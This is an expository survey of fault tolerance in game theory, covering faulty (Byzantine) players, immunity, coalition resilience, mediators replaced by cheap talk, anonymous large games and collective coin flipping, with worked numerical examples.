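In the restaurant game, eating out pays exactly 1 or exactly 0 on about nine nights out of ten. But if a resident asked 1,000 random people out of two million about their plans, the answers would change the expected payoff from eating out by an amount with a standard deviation of at most 0.011. With some payoffs, partial information helps even less. If a town builds a bridge only when the number of yes votes is odd, and everyone votes by tossing a coin, a resident who has seen all but one of the other votes still cannot tell whether changing their own vote would help.

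Real people do not see random samples. They see friends and neighbours, and sometimes the most prominent people in town. A theorem that Gradwohl and Reingold proved for independent players, and that Gradwohl and colleagues extended to weaker independence, deals with groups that are not random. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. For any group size m, there is a set of at most

8m/(pα²)

players such that seeing any m or fewer people outside this set changes the forecast of a given payoff by more than α with probability at most p.

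The proof starts with as many non-overlapping groups of up to m players as possible, each of which would change the forecast by more than α with probability greater than p. If each group is treated as a single player, the bound on pivotal players implies that there are fewer than 8/(pα²) groups, with at most m members each. Any other group of up to m players with the same influence must share a member with one of these, since otherwise it could have been added to the collection. Removing all their members therefore leaves no influential group of up to m players.

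For groups of ten, with p = 0.1 and α = 0.2 (a tenth of the range), the special set has at most 20,000 members. This bound is uninformative for a town with fewer people than that, but in a city of a million it is only 2% of the population. For random groups, the averaging argument gives a much stronger bound. Ten random people from that city would change the forecast by a tenth of its range with probability at most 0.025%. The theorem with the special set, however, covers any ten people, even a group of friends, provided that none of them is in the set. In the expert game, that set need contain only the expert.

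Neither result covers published totals, because a total depends on every player. In the version of the going-out game where the payoff drops once more than half of the others are out, a news report that 51% are out shows everybody which choice was better. Both results also still require independence. In the television example, observing 100 random people reveals the quality of the programme almost for certain, and observing even one reveals a good deal.

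### When knowing less causes more regret

Kalai warns, using the example of an uninsured car, that a parent who learns only that the child is late will wish for insurance far more often than one who learns the full truth. Adding prices to the example shows that these regrets are also smaller. Suppose an accident costs the parent 1 and insurance for the night costs 0.01, so going without insurance is the right decision beforehand. A parent who learns everything has a regret of 0.99 on the 0.1% of nights with an accident. A parent who learns only that the child is late, which happens on 2% of nights, faces a 5% chance of an accident, so insurance would save 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 on average. The second parent has regrets twenty times as often, but each is about 25 times smaller.

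Averaged over all nights, the chance to reconsider is worth 0.00099 with full information and 0.0008 with partial information. Someone with full information can ignore part of it, so partial information can never be worth more on average.

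## What it means for an equilibrium to tolerate faulty players

The results so far show that an equilibrium can withstand leaks, second thoughts and changes in the order of play, but they assume that everyone else keeps to the equilibrium. Some players may deviate because they misunderstand the game, have unusual aims or want to do harm. A faulty player may do anything, regardless of the effect on their own payoff. Computer scientists call such a player Byzantine, after a puzzle about generals and traitors.

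### From programmed machines to players with interests

Distributed computing is the study of networks of machines that work on a common task. Engineers can rarely predict how a machine will fail, so they look for protocols that work even if a limited number of machines behave arbitrarily. The standard problem is Byzantine agreement. A general and some soldiers, n people in all, exchange messages to choose between attack and retreat, and up to t of them are traitors. Everyone loyal must reach the same decision, and if the general is loyal, that decision must be the general's choice. Without cryptography this is possible only if n is greater than 3t. With three people and one traitor, a soldier who hears "attack" from the general, and hears from the other soldier that the general said "retreat", cannot tell which of them is lying.

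*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) describes a tradition in distributed computing in which the good participants follow the protocol and the bad ones try to break it. But *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) points out that while an engineer can program a non-faulty machine to follow instructions, a planner has to give people a reason to follow them.

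*Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) models a committee that decides which blocks of transactions to add to a shared record. Members are supposed to check each proposed block and vote for it if it is valid. Suppose ten of the 100 members are faulty and a block needs 60 votes. If the other 90 follow these instructions, valid blocks pass and invalid ones get at most ten votes.

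However, checking and voting cost money. If no other sound member votes, one member's vote brings the total to at most 11, so it achieves nothing. It is therefore an equilibrium for no sound member to vote, and the committee then never accepts a block. If invalid blocks cost the members enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the committee accepts exactly the valid ones. Some members check in that equilibrium because they are pivotal, meaning that an invalid block might pass without their checks. Requiring fewer votes makes it easier to accept blocks, but if the faulty members can reach the threshold by themselves, invalid blocks get in.

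### Three demands

As before, uᵢ(σ) is player i's expected payoff from the profile σ, and uᵢ(σ | T plays τ) is that payoff when the players in a set T play τ instead. One might impose three different conditions on σ.

**Fault tolerance** concerns whether my strategy is still my best choice. Eliaz calls σ t-fault-tolerant if, for every set T of at most t players, everything τ that they might do, every player i outside T and every alternative strategy s,

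uᵢ(σ | T plays τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ | T plays τ, i plays s).

Eliaz imagines a planner who e-mails instructions to n people in separate rooms. Each of them knows that up to t of the others may not have read or understood the message. If the instructions are t-fault-tolerant, anyone who understood them does best to follow them, whoever the faulty people are and whatever they do. With t = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and with t = n − 1 each player's equilibrium strategy is dominant.

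**Immunity** concerns whether faulty players can hurt me. Abraham and colleagues call σ t-immune if, for every T of at most t players, every τ and every player i outside T,

uᵢ(σ | T plays τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

Exact immunity is a strong requirement, so *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) adds a tolerance r, the most that faulty players may lower the others' payoffs. In the going-out game with 1,001 players, ten faulty players can lower anyone's payoff by up to 0.01, so the equilibrium is immune with r = 0.01 but not exactly immune.

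**Resilience** concerns coalitions that deviate for their own benefit. A profile σ is k-resilient if no coalition C of at most k players has a joint plan φ with uᵢ(σ | C plays φ) > uᵢ(σ) for every member i. Strong k-resilience also rules out plans that benefit only some members. Abraham and colleagues prefer the strong version because one player may control the rest of the coalition, for example by hijacking their computers, threatening them or promising them a share.

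Two older ideas are easy to confuse with these. Robert Aumann defined a strong Nash equilibrium in 1959 as one in which no coalition of any size can make all its members better off by changing strategies together. This condition does not cover faulty players. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium requires strategies to remain best responses under some pattern of very rare random mistakes by everyone, so it does not protect against a few players who are certain to misbehave.

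Faulty players need not be irrational. Abraham and colleagues mention Gnutella, a file-sharing network in which users gained nothing by sharing. Almost 70% of them shared no files, yet the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses. Perhaps these users enjoyed supplying everyone else. A designer who does not know what such players want has to allow for any behavior from them.

### Five small games

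None of the three demands implies either of the others. Two of the games that show this come from Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), where payoffs go up to 2.

In the first game, each of n players chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, everybody gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. In all other cases everybody gets 0. All choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone deviator gets 0, but any two players can double their payoffs by switching together. The equilibrium also does not tolerate even one faulty player. If one faulty player chooses 1, any other player gets 0 by staying with 0 and 2 by switching to 1.

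Halpern's second game is the fragile joint project again, with the payoffs doubled and the players at a bargaining table. Everybody gets 2 if all stay. Otherwise those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0, so a single faulty player who leaves gives the others a reason to leave too. Without a fault, though, no coalition of any size wants to leave, because its members would get 1 instead of 2.

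A fault can also harm me without changing my best choice. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If all bid honestly, the first wins, pays 0.5 and gains 0.3. If the third is faulty and bids 0.9, the first gains nothing. But the first could win only by bidding more than 0.9 and paying 0.9 for a painting worth 0.8 to them, so the honest bid remains best.

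The auction also shows the difference between the two versions of resilience. If the second bidder stays away, the first pays only 0.2 and gains 0.6, but the second gets 0 either way. Honest bidding is resilient because no coalition can make all its members better off. It is not strongly resilient, because the first bidder gains when the second stays away, and a small bribe to the second would make both better off.

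Next, suppose three people each get 0.5 as long as nobody robs a shared safe. Each can leave it alone, unlock it or reach in. If somebody unlocks it and others reach in, those who reach in split 1 between them and everyone else gets 0. Both steps are needed, so if everyone else leaves the safe alone, no single person can hurt the others. But if a faulty person unlocks it, either of the others could get 1 instead of 0.5 by reaching in while the third person leaves it alone.

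Finally, suppose two people each have 0.2, and each can give it up so that the other receives 0.6. In this prisoner's dilemma, keeping the money is dominant, and a faulty partner can only make me richer. But if both give, both end up with 0.6.

| Profile | After one fault, is my strategy still best? | Is my payoff safe from one fault? | Is it impossible for a pair to both gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
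| All choose 0 | no | no | no |
| All stay at the bargaining table | no | no | yes |
| Honest bids in the auction | yes | no | yes |
| Nobody touches the safe | no | yes | yes |
| Both keep their money | yes | yes | no |

### Joining immunity and resilience

Abraham and colleagues combine the last two demands. In the version that Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, give, a profile σ is (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and if, for every set T of at most t players and every separate coalition C of at most k players, there are no plans τ and φ with

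uᵢ(σ | T plays τ, C plays φ) > uᵢ(σ | T plays τ) for every i in C.

The formula in the 2006 paper covers only the payoffs of the coalition's members, so the 2007 paper adds immunity explicitly.

The second condition requires resilience whatever the faulty players do, not only when nobody is faulty. Leaving the safe alone is a 1-immune Nash equilibrium but is not (1, 1)-robust, because one faulty person can give another a reason to steal. When k = 1, the second condition is the same as Eliaz's, so a profile is (1, t)-robust exactly when it is both t-fault-tolerant and t-immune. A (1, 0)-robust profile is a Nash equilibrium.

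It also matters whether the members of a coalition can talk. Abraham and colleagues describe a game in which players 1 and 2 each have a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Players 3 and 4 can each pass, for a payoff of 1, or guess player 1's bit, for 5 if right and −5 if wrong. Players 1 and 2 both receive whatever player 3 gets if player 2's bit is 0, and whatever player 4 gets if it is 1. If nobody can communicate, a guess is worth 0 on average, so players 3 and 4 do better to pass. But if player 1 can tell player 3 the bit, player 3 gets 5, and players 1 and 2 get 3 on average. (The paper gives 2.5, but 3 follows from its payoffs.) The definition of resilience therefore lets coalition members exchange messages, even when the game does not allow it.

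Many games have no (k, t)-robust equilibrium except when k = 1 and t = 0, which is Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma above has only one equilibrium, and both players do better if they deviate from it together. Someone who wants robustness may therefore have to design the game to provide it, which Eliaz does differently from Abraham and colleagues.

### Choosing for a group with faulty members

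Eliaz considers a planner who wants a group's decision to follow a social choice rule, which specifies the acceptable outcomes for each possible combination of the members' preferences. The members know each other's preferences, but the planner does not. The planner wants to design a game whose t-fault-tolerant equilibria produce exactly the acceptable outcomes, and whose outcome remains acceptable when any t players depart from such an equilibrium. The auction shows why the second requirement is needed, since honest bidding is as fault-tolerant as possible, yet one faulty bid gives the painting to the wrong person.

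Eliaz proves that such a game exists if there are at least three players, t is less than n/2 − 1, and the rule has two properties:

- *No veto power.* If at least n − 1 players rank an outcome first, it is acceptable.
- *t-monotonicity.* Suppose an outcome c is acceptable under the preferences p but not under p′. Then there are an alternative b and a group of at least t + 1 players, all of whom like c at least as much as b under p, and at least one of whom prefers b to c under p′.

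When t = 0, this is Eric Maskin's theorem on Nash equilibrium. A dictatorship satisfies Maskin's condition but fails Eliaz's for every t above 0, which makes sense because the dictator might be faulty.

In Eliaz's game, each player announces everybody's preferences, an outcome acceptable under those preferences, and a whole number. With ten players and t = 3, the rules are as follows.

1. If at least seven players announce the same preferences and outcome, the group gets that outcome.
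2. If exactly six do, the group still gets their outcome unless the other four all agree on a different announcement. In that case the group gets the four's outcome, but only if, according to the preferences that the six announced, none of the four prefers it.
3. Otherwise the player with the highest number chooses.

Suppose every sound player tells the truth. Three faulty players cannot change the outcome, since seven announcements still agree. A sound player who joined them could change it, but only to something that this player likes no better. Now suppose that everyone announces the same false preferences and the resulting outcome is unacceptable. By t-monotonicity, there are four players, one of whom truly prefers some alternative to that outcome, and the second rule would let the four obtain it. If the other three were faulty and asked for that alternative, this player would want to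 join them, so the false announcement is not 3-fault-tolerant. The third rule discourages general disagreement, because anybody can win by naming a higher number.

The condition t < n/2 − 1 ensures that the t + 1 challengers in the second rule are always fewer than the n − t − 1 players they challenge. A group of 1,001 can therefore have up to 499 faulty members.

Eliaz acknowledges a weak point in this argument. The false announcement is not fault-tolerant, but it is still a Nash equilibrium, because one honest dissenter among ten cannot change the outcome. If people are sure that nobody is faulty, they can get stuck in that equilibrium. Eliaz replies that they would have to know exactly what the others expect the faulty players to do, whereas a fault-tolerant equilibrium requires no such knowledge. The planner must also choose t in advance, and a game designed for three faulty players may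 not work as intended for two.

### Replacing a mediator with conversation

Abraham and colleagues start from a game that has a robust equilibrium when the players can use a trusted mediator. Byzantine agreement, for example, is easy with a mediator, because the general tells the mediator what to do and the mediator tells everyone else. They ask whether the players can get the same result by talking among themselves. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because messages don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody.

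The answer depends on n, k and t, and on what else is available. A punishment strategy (second row of this table) leaves everybody worse off than the equilibrium does, as long as all but k + t players use it.

| Group size | What the players can do by talking | Smallest group for k = 1, t = 1 | Smallest group for k = 10, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | replace the mediator exactly, without knowing each other's payoffs | 7 | 46 |
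| n > 2k + 3t | the same, if they know the payoffs and have a punishment strategy | 6 | 36 |
| n > 2k + 2t | replace it up to a gain of ε, if they can broadcast to everyone at once | 5 | 31 |
| n > k + 3t | replace it up to a gain of ε, using cryptography | 5 | 26 |
| n > k + t | the same, if there is also a trusted system for verifying who sent a message | 3 | 16 |

The 2007 paper proves that the first four limits cannot be lowered in general. For smaller groups with the same resources, there is always some game in which conversation cannot replace the mediator, though it may work in others.

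The first limit comes from secret sharing. To hide a number among n players, pick a random polynomial of degree d whose value at 0 is the secret, and give each player a share, which is the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Any d + 1 shares determine the polynomial, while d shares reveal nothing about the secret. The coalition and the faulty players have k + t shares between them, so d must be at least k + t. If they all lie about their shares, the others can still work out the polynomial as long as n is at least d + 1 + 2(k + t), which is 3(k + t) + 1 when d = k + t. The players can do the mediator's calculations on such shares without anyone seeing the others' inputs.

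Self-interested players raise another problem, because each may want to learn the answer without letting the others learn it. Suppose the answer is worth 1 to a player who learns it alone, 0.6 to each player if everybody learns it, and 0 if nobody does. If everyone must reveal a share in a known final round, a player does better by keeping quiet and collecting the others' shares. Abraham and colleagues solve this by running many rounds, most of which may be fake. Each round is real with probability α, and players discover whether it was real only after revealing their shares. If anyone keeps quiet, the others stop. Keeping quiet therefore has an expected payoff of α, compared with 0.6 for cooperating, so no player gains by it if α is at most 0.6. With α = 0.5, the players need two rounds on average.

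The conversation has no maximum length, and the 2007 paper shows that this is unavoidable when n lies between the first two limits in the table. If the conversation had to end by some fixed round, the threat of punishment would eventually stop deterring players, and the same reasoning as in the known final round would apply.

All this assumes that messages arrive on time. If they can be delayed indefinitely and no players are faulty, replacing a mediator while resisting coalitions of k players requires n > 4k instead of n > 3k. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that n > 4k still suffices when players must also have good reasons to follow their strategies after unexpected events.

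### Making betrayal profitable

Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions*, protect an equilibrium by giving players more options. In their example, three pirates split 300 coins equally unless exactly two defect, in which case those two get 150 each and the third gets nothing. It is a Nash equilibrium for all three to cooperate, but it is not 2-resilient because two pirates gain by defecting together.

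In a variant of this game, the pirates can also choose "betray". Two pirates who both defect still get 150 coins each, but if one betrays while the other defects, the betrayer gets all 300. If both betray, the third pirate gets everything. When two pirates agree to defect, each would therefore rather betray the other. Geffner and Tennenholtz call an equilibrium semi-strong if, whenever a coalition has a plan that benefits all its members, at least one of them has a reason to break it.

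A designer can provably make any Nash equilibrium of any game with bounded payoffs semi-strong by adding actions. If the players' types are independent, every player also does at least as well in the original equilibrium as in any other equilibrium of the extended game. In a game with ten players and two actions each, this takes at most 40 actions per player. If the types are linked, the construction uses 1,026 actions per player, and the guarantee is weaker and applies to the total payoff of any two or more players.

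When the equilibrium is pure, rewarding players who report a deviator is enough. When players randomise, nobody can tell a deviation from an unlucky draw, so Geffner and Tennenholtz let players bet on each other's actions. Suppose a player should go out with probability 0.6. A bet that she stays home could win 0.06 or lose 0.05, which loses money on average if she follows the equilibrium. But if two players secretly agree to stay home, either can bet that the other will stay home and be certain to win.

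This construction works against coalitions, but it can make faults more dangerous. If one pirate is faulty and defects, another could gain 50 coins by defecting too in the original game, but 200 by betraying in the extended game. The designer must also be able to attach any payoffs to the new actions, and conspirators who trust each other can still cheat the third pirate.

*SNARE* (2026) applies a similar idea to Byzantine consensus, where a coalition may support a fork, meaning two conflicting versions of the shared record. The protocol uses baiting, which rewards coalition members who expose the others. It is designed to be (k, t)-robust against coalitions larger than the number of faulty members an ordinary protocol can withstand.

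### Preparing for the worst case

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives players a different objective. They assume that the others' behaviour may differ from the equilibrium by up to some distance r, and choose the strategy with the best worst-case payoff within that range. With r = 0 the result is a Nash equilibrium. When r is very large, players choose security strategies, which maximize the payoff they can guarantee whatever the others do.

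Suppose two people are at a bargaining table and each allows for a probability of up to r that the other will leave. Staying then has a worst-case payoff of 2(1 − r) and leaving has a payoff of 1, so both can stay if r is at most one half, and both leave if r is larger.

These equilibria exist under mild conditions, for instance when every player has finitely many actions. Fault-tolerant equilibria need not exist, because they require each player's strategy to be best against everything the faulty players might do. The drawback of the equilibria that do exist under mild conditions is that players may give up a good outcome for fear of faults that never happen. For example, two people may both leave the table and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each by staying.

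## How many faulty players large games tolerate

Eliaz obtains fault tolerance by redesigning the game, and Abraham and colleagues by letting the players talk. *Fault tolerance in large games* (Gradwohl and Reingold 2014, first presented at a conference in 2008) examines how much tolerance large games have without such changes. If no player can change another's payoff by much, every equilibrium tolerates faults by a constant share of the players. If payoffs can change abruptly but depend only on how many people take each action, at least one equilibrium tolerates on the order of √n faulty players, where n is the total number of players. For large games in general, Gradwohl and Reingold find "some non-trivial resilience against faults".

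### When no player matters much

Take any equilibrium σ, any set T of t faulty players and any sound player i. Whatever i does, each faulty player can move i's payoff by at most the Lipschitz constant λ, so all of them can move it by at most tλ. At worst they make i's equilibrium strategy worse by tλ and some alternative s better by tλ. In symbols,

uᵢ(σ | T plays τ, i plays s) ≤ uᵢ(σ | i plays s) + tλ ≤ uᵢ(σ) + tλ ≤ uᵢ(σ | T plays τ) + 2tλ.

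The middle step holds because σ is an equilibrium. Player i can therefore gain at most 2tλ by switching, so every equilibrium is (t, 2tλ)-fault-tolerant. For a given ε, every equilibrium tolerates up to ε/(2λ) faulty players. In the going-out game with 1,001 players, λ is 0.001, so every equilibrium tolerates 50 faulty players when ε = 0.1. For the same ε, the tolerated share is about 5% in a town of any size.

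Some equilibria of this game tolerate many more. Suppose h = 0.4 and everyone goes out with probability 0.6. Each faulty player who stays home for certain raises the payoff from going out by 0.0006. A sound player stays home with probability 0.4, so they gain 0.4 × 0.0006 = 0.00024 per fault by switching to going out for certain. The gain per fault is the same if the faulty players all go out instead, so this equilibrium tolerates 416 faults. The pure equilibrium in which exactly 600 people go out tolerates 100.

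The tolerated share of faulty players stays constant as n grows only if λ shrinks like 1/n. In the restaurant game, where λ is 0.01, the bound allows five faulty players in a town of two million.

Faulty players can lower a sound player's payoff by at most tλ, so every equilibrium is also approximately immune. This need not hold in small games. In *Does Nash Envy Immunity?*, Yu (2017) gives an example in which two friends each get 4 if both go to the cinema. If one goes shopping instead, the shopper gets 3 and the other gets 1, and if both go shopping, both get 0. Going to the cinema together is an equilibrium, but either friend can lower the other's payoff by 3 while losing only 1. Yu shows that every two-player game has some immune profile, though it may not be an equilibrium. Any equilibrium of the new game in which each player's payoff is minus the other's original payoff is immune, because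 neither player can lower the other's original payoff by changing strategy.

Coalitions have little to gain either. Suppose t players deviate together from an equilibrium. The other t − 1 members can raise a member's payoff by at most (t − 1)λ above what that member would get by deviating alone, and deviating alone gains nothing. Each member therefore gains at most (t − 1)λ, which is 0.1 for a coalition of 101 people in the going-out game. The gain a coalition can actually share among its members is much smaller. If the 101 draw lots to send 30 members out, those 30 get 0.431 and the rest get 0.4, so each member gains about 0.009 on average.

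Together, the two arguments imply that if t players are faulty and k others collude, a colluder gains at most (2t + k − 1)λ. Equilibria of these games are therefore approximately (k, t)-robust in the sense of Abraham and colleagues.

Gradwohl and Reingold also consider asynchronous play, in which people act at different times and some see what others have done. When λ is low, faulty players have little more influence if they wait, because each can change another player's payoff by at most λ, whatever the others have done. Suppose ten of the 1,001 players are faulty and choose last, after seeing what everyone else chose. With probability at least 98.6%, the payoff from going out is still within 0.06 of its expected value of 0.4, so a sound player who then saw everyone's choice would gain less than 0.06 by changing.

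### Anonymous games with abrupt payoffs

In another version of the going-out game, going out gives a payoff of 0.75 if at most half of the other players go out and 0.5 if more than half do. Staying home always gives 0.625, and there are 10,001 players. Since λ is 0.25, the bound 2tλ is at least 0.5 with even one faulty player. Payoffs in this game never differ by more than 0.25, so the bound is uninformative.

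This game has a pure equilibrium in which exactly 5,001 people go out, but a single fault breaks it. If one person who should stay home goes out, each of the 5,001 faces 5,001 others instead of 5,000 and could gain 0.125 by staying home. In the mixed equilibrium, everybody goes out with a probability very close to one half. If 20 faulty players all go out there, a sound player can gain only about 0.01 by changing strategy, and if 100 do, about 0.04.

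The mixed equilibrium does better because the size of the crowd is already uncertain. Suppose 10,000 people toss fair coins. The number of heads usually falls within 100 of 5,000, and even the most likely number, 5,000, has a probability of only 0.008. If one person shows heads instead of tails, the whole distribution shifts up by one. *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games* measures this shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here, that distance equals the probability of the most likely number, so one fault moves the distribution by at most 0.008, and five faults by at most 0.04. A payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on the number of heads then changes by at most 0.04 on average, even if it jumps sharply at some number. The gain from switching is the difference between two such payoffs,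 so it changes by at most 0.08.

If all 10,000 chose definite sides, a single fault would change the number for certain. The distance would be 1 instead of 0.008.

The same reasoning improves the result for the restaurant game. When two million people toss coins, one fault changes the distribution of diners by at most 0.00056, and eating at home always gives the same payoff. The coin-tossing equilibrium therefore tolerates about 177 faults at ε = 0.1, compared with five under the bound that uses only λ.

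Games with no equilibrium in which players toss fair coins can still tolerate faults if players randomize a little. In *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016), every player departs from a chosen action with a small probability. *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games* analyses a version in which each player follows the chosen action with probability 1 − δ and otherwise picks an action at random. This lowers a player's payoff by at most δ. With two actions, each fault then shifts the distribution of the crowd's actions by about 1/√(πnδ), and the smoothed game has a low enough Lipschitz constant for a pure approximate equilibrium to exist. For a fixed ε, the number of tolerable faults therefore grows like √n.

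The constant in front of √n is small. With a million players, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/30, the random choices use 0.033 of the allowed gain and the inexactness of the equilibrium uses another 0.012. Each fault uses at most 0.0062, so the remaining 0.055 is enough for eight faults.

| Players | If λ = 1/n, every equilibrium tolerates | If payoffs can jump, this method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
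| 10,000 | 500 | nothing |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 8 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 105 |

Games with more actions tolerate fewer faulty players, because the players spread over more actions and the number choosing each one varies less. With ten actions, each faulty player does about three times as much harm as with two.

The equilibrium this produces is necessarily approximate. Gradwohl and Kalai speak of a "Nash equilibrium" that tolerates on the order of √n faults, but some anonymous games have no exact equilibrium that tolerates even one. Suppose that 100 players each get 0.01 more from action A than from action B, whatever the others do. One more player does better with A if everyone else chooses A, and otherwise does better with B by 0.9. The only exact equilibrium is for everyone to choose A, but if a single faulty player chooses B, the last player would gain 0.9 by switching to B. If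 each of the 100 instead chooses B with probability 0.1, this lowers their expected payoff by only 0.001. The last player can then safely choose B, because even if 50 of the 100 are faulty, the chance that nobody else chooses B is at most about 0.5%.

The guarantee can fail completely when players have private types. The version of the expert game that rewards non-experts for matching the expert's choice is anonymous in Kalai's sense. But a faulty expert can always choose the computer that a given non-expert is less likely to choose, so that non-expert could gain at least 0.5 by switching. The result on √n faults can therefore be relied on only in games where the number of people taking each action is all that matters.

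No general theorem could guarantee tolerance of many more than √n faulty players. In the game with a jump at one half, if 10,001 players choose independently, the number who go out has a standard deviation of at most about 50. In an equilibrium with ε = 0.05, the average number must be within about 100 of 5,000, since otherwise one choice would very probably be better and some players would gain more than ε by switching to it. Then 400 faulty players can push the number so far past 5,000 that someone who goes out could gain more than ε by staying home, so no profile of this game tolerates 400 faults.

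Other anonymous games tolerate far more than √n faulty players. *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games* describes a party that some people enjoy only if the number of guests is even, and others only if it is odd. No pure profile is close to an equilibrium. But if everybody tosses a coin to decide whether to go, the number of guests is equally likely to be even or odd whatever any one player does, as long as one other sound player keeps tossing. With payoffs of 1 and 0, no player can then gain by changing strategy, so the equilibrium stays exact with up to n − 2 faulty players.

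The party example also shows that fault tolerance is limited when people act at different times. A guest who chooses last and has seen everyone else's choice can always make the number even or odd. In games with abrupt payoffs, the randomness protects an equilibrium only while the players, including the faulty ones, have seen a limited part of the crowd's choices.

### Small groups in games of any kind

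The matching version of the expert game also shows that no theorem about all games can cover every small group, because in this game even a group of one is too many. The theorem on small groups that Gradwohl and colleagues generalised handles such players by excluding a set of at most 8m/(pα²) players. Seeing any m or fewer of the remaining players rarely changes the forecast of a given payoff by more than α.

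The same result limits the damage that faulty players can do. Suppose that everyone in a city of a million tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions. Any five people then have 32 combinations of actions, each with probability 1/32. If we choose p just below 1/32, none of these combinations counts as rare. Then no five people outside the special set can change the expected payoff by more than α, even if they choose their actions to do damage. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and α is 0.2, the special set has at most about 32,000 members.

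For groups of ten, however, there are 1,024 combinations, and the limit on the special set is about two million, more than the city's whole population. The largest group this argument can handle grows only like log n. The argument also works only if the equilibrium gives some probability to whatever the faulty players do. If everybody is certain to join the joint project, a single player who stays out does something that never happens in equilibrium, and the theorem does not limit the damage.

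### Flipping a coin together

The best rules for withstanding a group can be quite different from those for withstanding individuals. Computer scientists have studied this through collective coin flipping, where n people want to produce one random bit that a coalition cannot control. In the model that Ben-Or and Linial introduced in 1985, everybody hears every message and the colluders have unlimited computing power, so cryptography does not help. In each round the colluders speak last, after hearing everyone else.

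Suppose 10,001 people each announce a random bit and the majority decides. If 100 of them collude to announce 1, the result is 1 with probability 84%, and if 200 do, 98%. It takes about √n colluders among n people to sway the vote, which is also how many faults it takes to upset the going-out game with a jump at one half.

No other rule that looks only at the number of ones is better. Four hundred colluders who speak last choose how many ones to add, so they can bring the total to almost any number near 5,000. If the rule gives 0 and 1 equally often, some totals within their reach give 0 and others give 1. The odd-or-even rule is the worst, because whoever speaks last decides the result, although nobody has any influence beforehand.

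To resist more than about √n colluders, a rule has to treat people differently depending on who they are. Giving each person a tiny influence is not enough. Ben-Or and Linial's rule splits people into groups and returns 1 if every member of some group announces 1. With a million people in groups of 16, the result is 1 about 61% of the time, and each person's influence is only about 0.00001. But the 16 members of one group can force a 1, which raises its probability by 0.39, even though their separate influences add up to only 0.0002.

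Miklós Ajtai and Nathan Linial found a rule that withstands coalitions of order n/(log n)². By the theorem of Kahn and colleagues, every rule of this kind gives some person a probability of at least order (log n)/n of being decisive. Adding such people to a coalition one at a time therefore gives it control of the result after about n/log n steps. Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* that nobody has closed the gap between these two figures. The table shows the coalition sizes, ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2.

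| | Size of coalition | 1 million people | 1 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sways a majority vote | √n | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Fails against Ajtai and Linial's rule | n/(log n)² | 2,500 | 1.1 million |
| Sways every rule with one bit each and one round | n/log n | 50,000 | 33 million |
| Sways every procedure, however long | n/2 | 500,000 | 500 million |

A group can resist colluders much better if its members exchange messages over several rounds. They can first elect a leader, who then tosses a coin for everybody, so the colluders succeed only if they get one of their own elected. Alon and Naor (1993) proved in *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions* that some procedures withstand a coalition containing a constant share c of the group. The probability that such a coalition can influence the result is at most a fixed constant times c, a bound that is informative only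 when c is below one third.

The number of rounds this takes depends on how long people's messages may be. If messages can be long, the best procedures need about log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. It is at most 5 for any real population. If each person may send only one bit per round, the best known procedures need about log n rounds.

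Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that with one bit per round, a coalition of 1% of the players can force some result with probability 99% unless there are at least log* n rounds, give or take a constant. The limit also holds for longer messages, as long as they are slightly shorter than those the best procedures use, so those procedures are close to the best possible. They also found a one-round rule for electing a leader in which each player sends one bit. It elects a sound leader with probability 99% against coalitions of order n/(log n)², the same order that Ajtai and Linial's rule withstands.

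These results concern rules that a designer can choose. Players in a large game must take the payoff rule as given, and if it resembles a majority vote, about √n of them can upset the equilibrium.

### Exact tolerance

So far, sound players have been willing to ignore gains of up to ε. Without that allowance, large games often tolerate no faults. Suppose 11 people play the original going-out game with h = 0.4, and seven of them go out. Each of the seven faces six others, so going out gives a payoff of 0.4, the same as staying home. This is an equilibrium. If one of the four people at home goes out too, the payoff from going out falls to 0.3, and each of the seven could gain 0.1 by staying home. With 1,001 players and 601 of them out, one defector still makes going out suboptimal for the 601, but each could gain only 0.001 by staying home. The gain shrinks as the number of players grows, but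 it never reaches zero.

Gradwohl and Reingold's theorems therefore do not cover ε = 0. Vasal and Berry (2020), in *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, look for exactly tolerant equilibria in anonymous games where everyone has the same payoff function. Their definition is looser than Eliaz's because it assumes that everyone knows who the t faulty players are, and only the others need a plan. A plan that meets their definition may not extend to one that meets Eliaz's. Suppose six people each choose A, B or C, and get 1 if at least one other person makes the same choice. If the two faulty players are known, two of the others can choose A and two can choose B, and nobody has a reason to change. But no way of filling in the last two choices gives an equilibrium that tolerates any two faults, because A or B always has only two or three users, and all but one of them could be faulty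 and switch, leaving the last one alone. If all six choose A, the equilibrium tolerates any four faults.

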